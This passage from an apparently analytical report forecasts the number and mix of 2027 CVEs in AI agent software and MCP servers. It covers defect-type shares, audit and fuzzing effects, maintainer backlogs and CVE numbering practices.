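| Share in listed packages | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| High or Critical share | – | 6% | 3% |
| Exploited share | – | – | 41% |

Better severity data would therefore barely improve the forecast of severe flaws. Knowing which products attackers will target would most improve the forecast of exploited flaws. If attackers stop targeting Langflow and don't find a replacement, the number of exploited flaws could be near the bottom of the interval, however many CVEs there are.

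### The mix of defects

A forecast of defect types should cover only CVEs labeled with a specific type. TrendAI had defect types for 664 of its 6,086 AI-related CVEs, and in Kaspersky's data on AI products, "undetermined" has been the most common type in every quarter since the start of 2025.

Injection made up at most 32% of the GitHub advisories for AI-related packages but over 60% of TrendAI's MCP flaws. The dataset by He and colleagues contains 24 flaws, of which 16 are command injection, remote code execution or path traversal. The researchers trace 18 of the 24 to poor input checking and four to weak access control. Kaspersky gives more weight to access control and authentication, naming both, along with injection, as the main problems in AI software.

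| Defect group | Central share in 2027 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Injection of commands, code, queries or web scripts | 40% | 25–60% |
| Access control and authentication | 25% | 12–40% |
| Path traversal | 12% | 6–22% |
| Everything else | 23% | 10–40% |

These shares are judgements, and they depend mostly on which packages researchers examine. Many new records for small MCP servers would raise the share of injection flaws. Another burst of OpenClaw advisories would probably raise the share of access-control flaws, since a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories concern the gateway and a sixth concern the component that decides which commands the agent may run.

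### When to revise the forecast

The median forecast is that the list would gain about 98 CVEs a month. Two successive months above 200 would justify a higher growth factor if the records were spread over many projects. If most came from one project, it would be better to add that batch to the forecast and leave the growth factor unchanged. Publishing a second forecast that excludes OpenClaw would make the difference easy to see.

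A mass audit could change the forecast within weeks. The ToFu fuzzer found 253 confirmed flaws in MCP servers. If 63% of them received CVE numbers, as in the VIPER-MCP study, they would add about 160 records, or 13% of the median forecast, provided all the servers were on the list. The SCAN-MCP sample implied about 12,500 flaws, and assigning CVE numbers to even a tenth of those could double the forecast. Early signs of an audit would include conference programmes, bug-bounty announcements and bulk requests to CNAs.

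Many vulnerability reports are already waiting for a response. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers by November 2026, and the maintainers had fixed 165 (5%). Those reports cover all kinds of open-source software, but agent packages probably have a similar backlog. If maintainers suddenly fixed a larger share of reports, CVE records would appear for vulnerabilities found months earlier. More people are also looking for vulnerabilities. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before.

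Changes in how CVE numbers are assigned could raise or lower the count. OpenClaw had at least 600 advisories but only 401 CVEs, so numbering the rest in 2027 would add about 200 records, or 17% of the median, even if no new flaws were found. Gamblin expects GitHub's growth to level off once it has numbered its old advisories. Maintainers could also start treating minor flaws as ordinary bugs. Cornelißen notes that over 90% of recent years' submissions to curl, which now takes reports of such flaws in public, were below High severity. If agent projects went further and stopped requesting CVE numbers for minor flaws, the count would fall and the share of severe flaws would rise.

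A move away from MCP would affect the list more than the total. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Forkast counted about 15,930 active public servers in four registries in early August 2026, and that OX Security examined more than 15,000 in September. A sustained fall in the number of servers, or in downloads of the official kits, would suggest that developers were adopting something else. Flaws in the replacement would count as agent software but not as listed packages, so the forecaster should lower the 60% and keep the growth factor. Researchers could keep finding flaws in the old servers for years.
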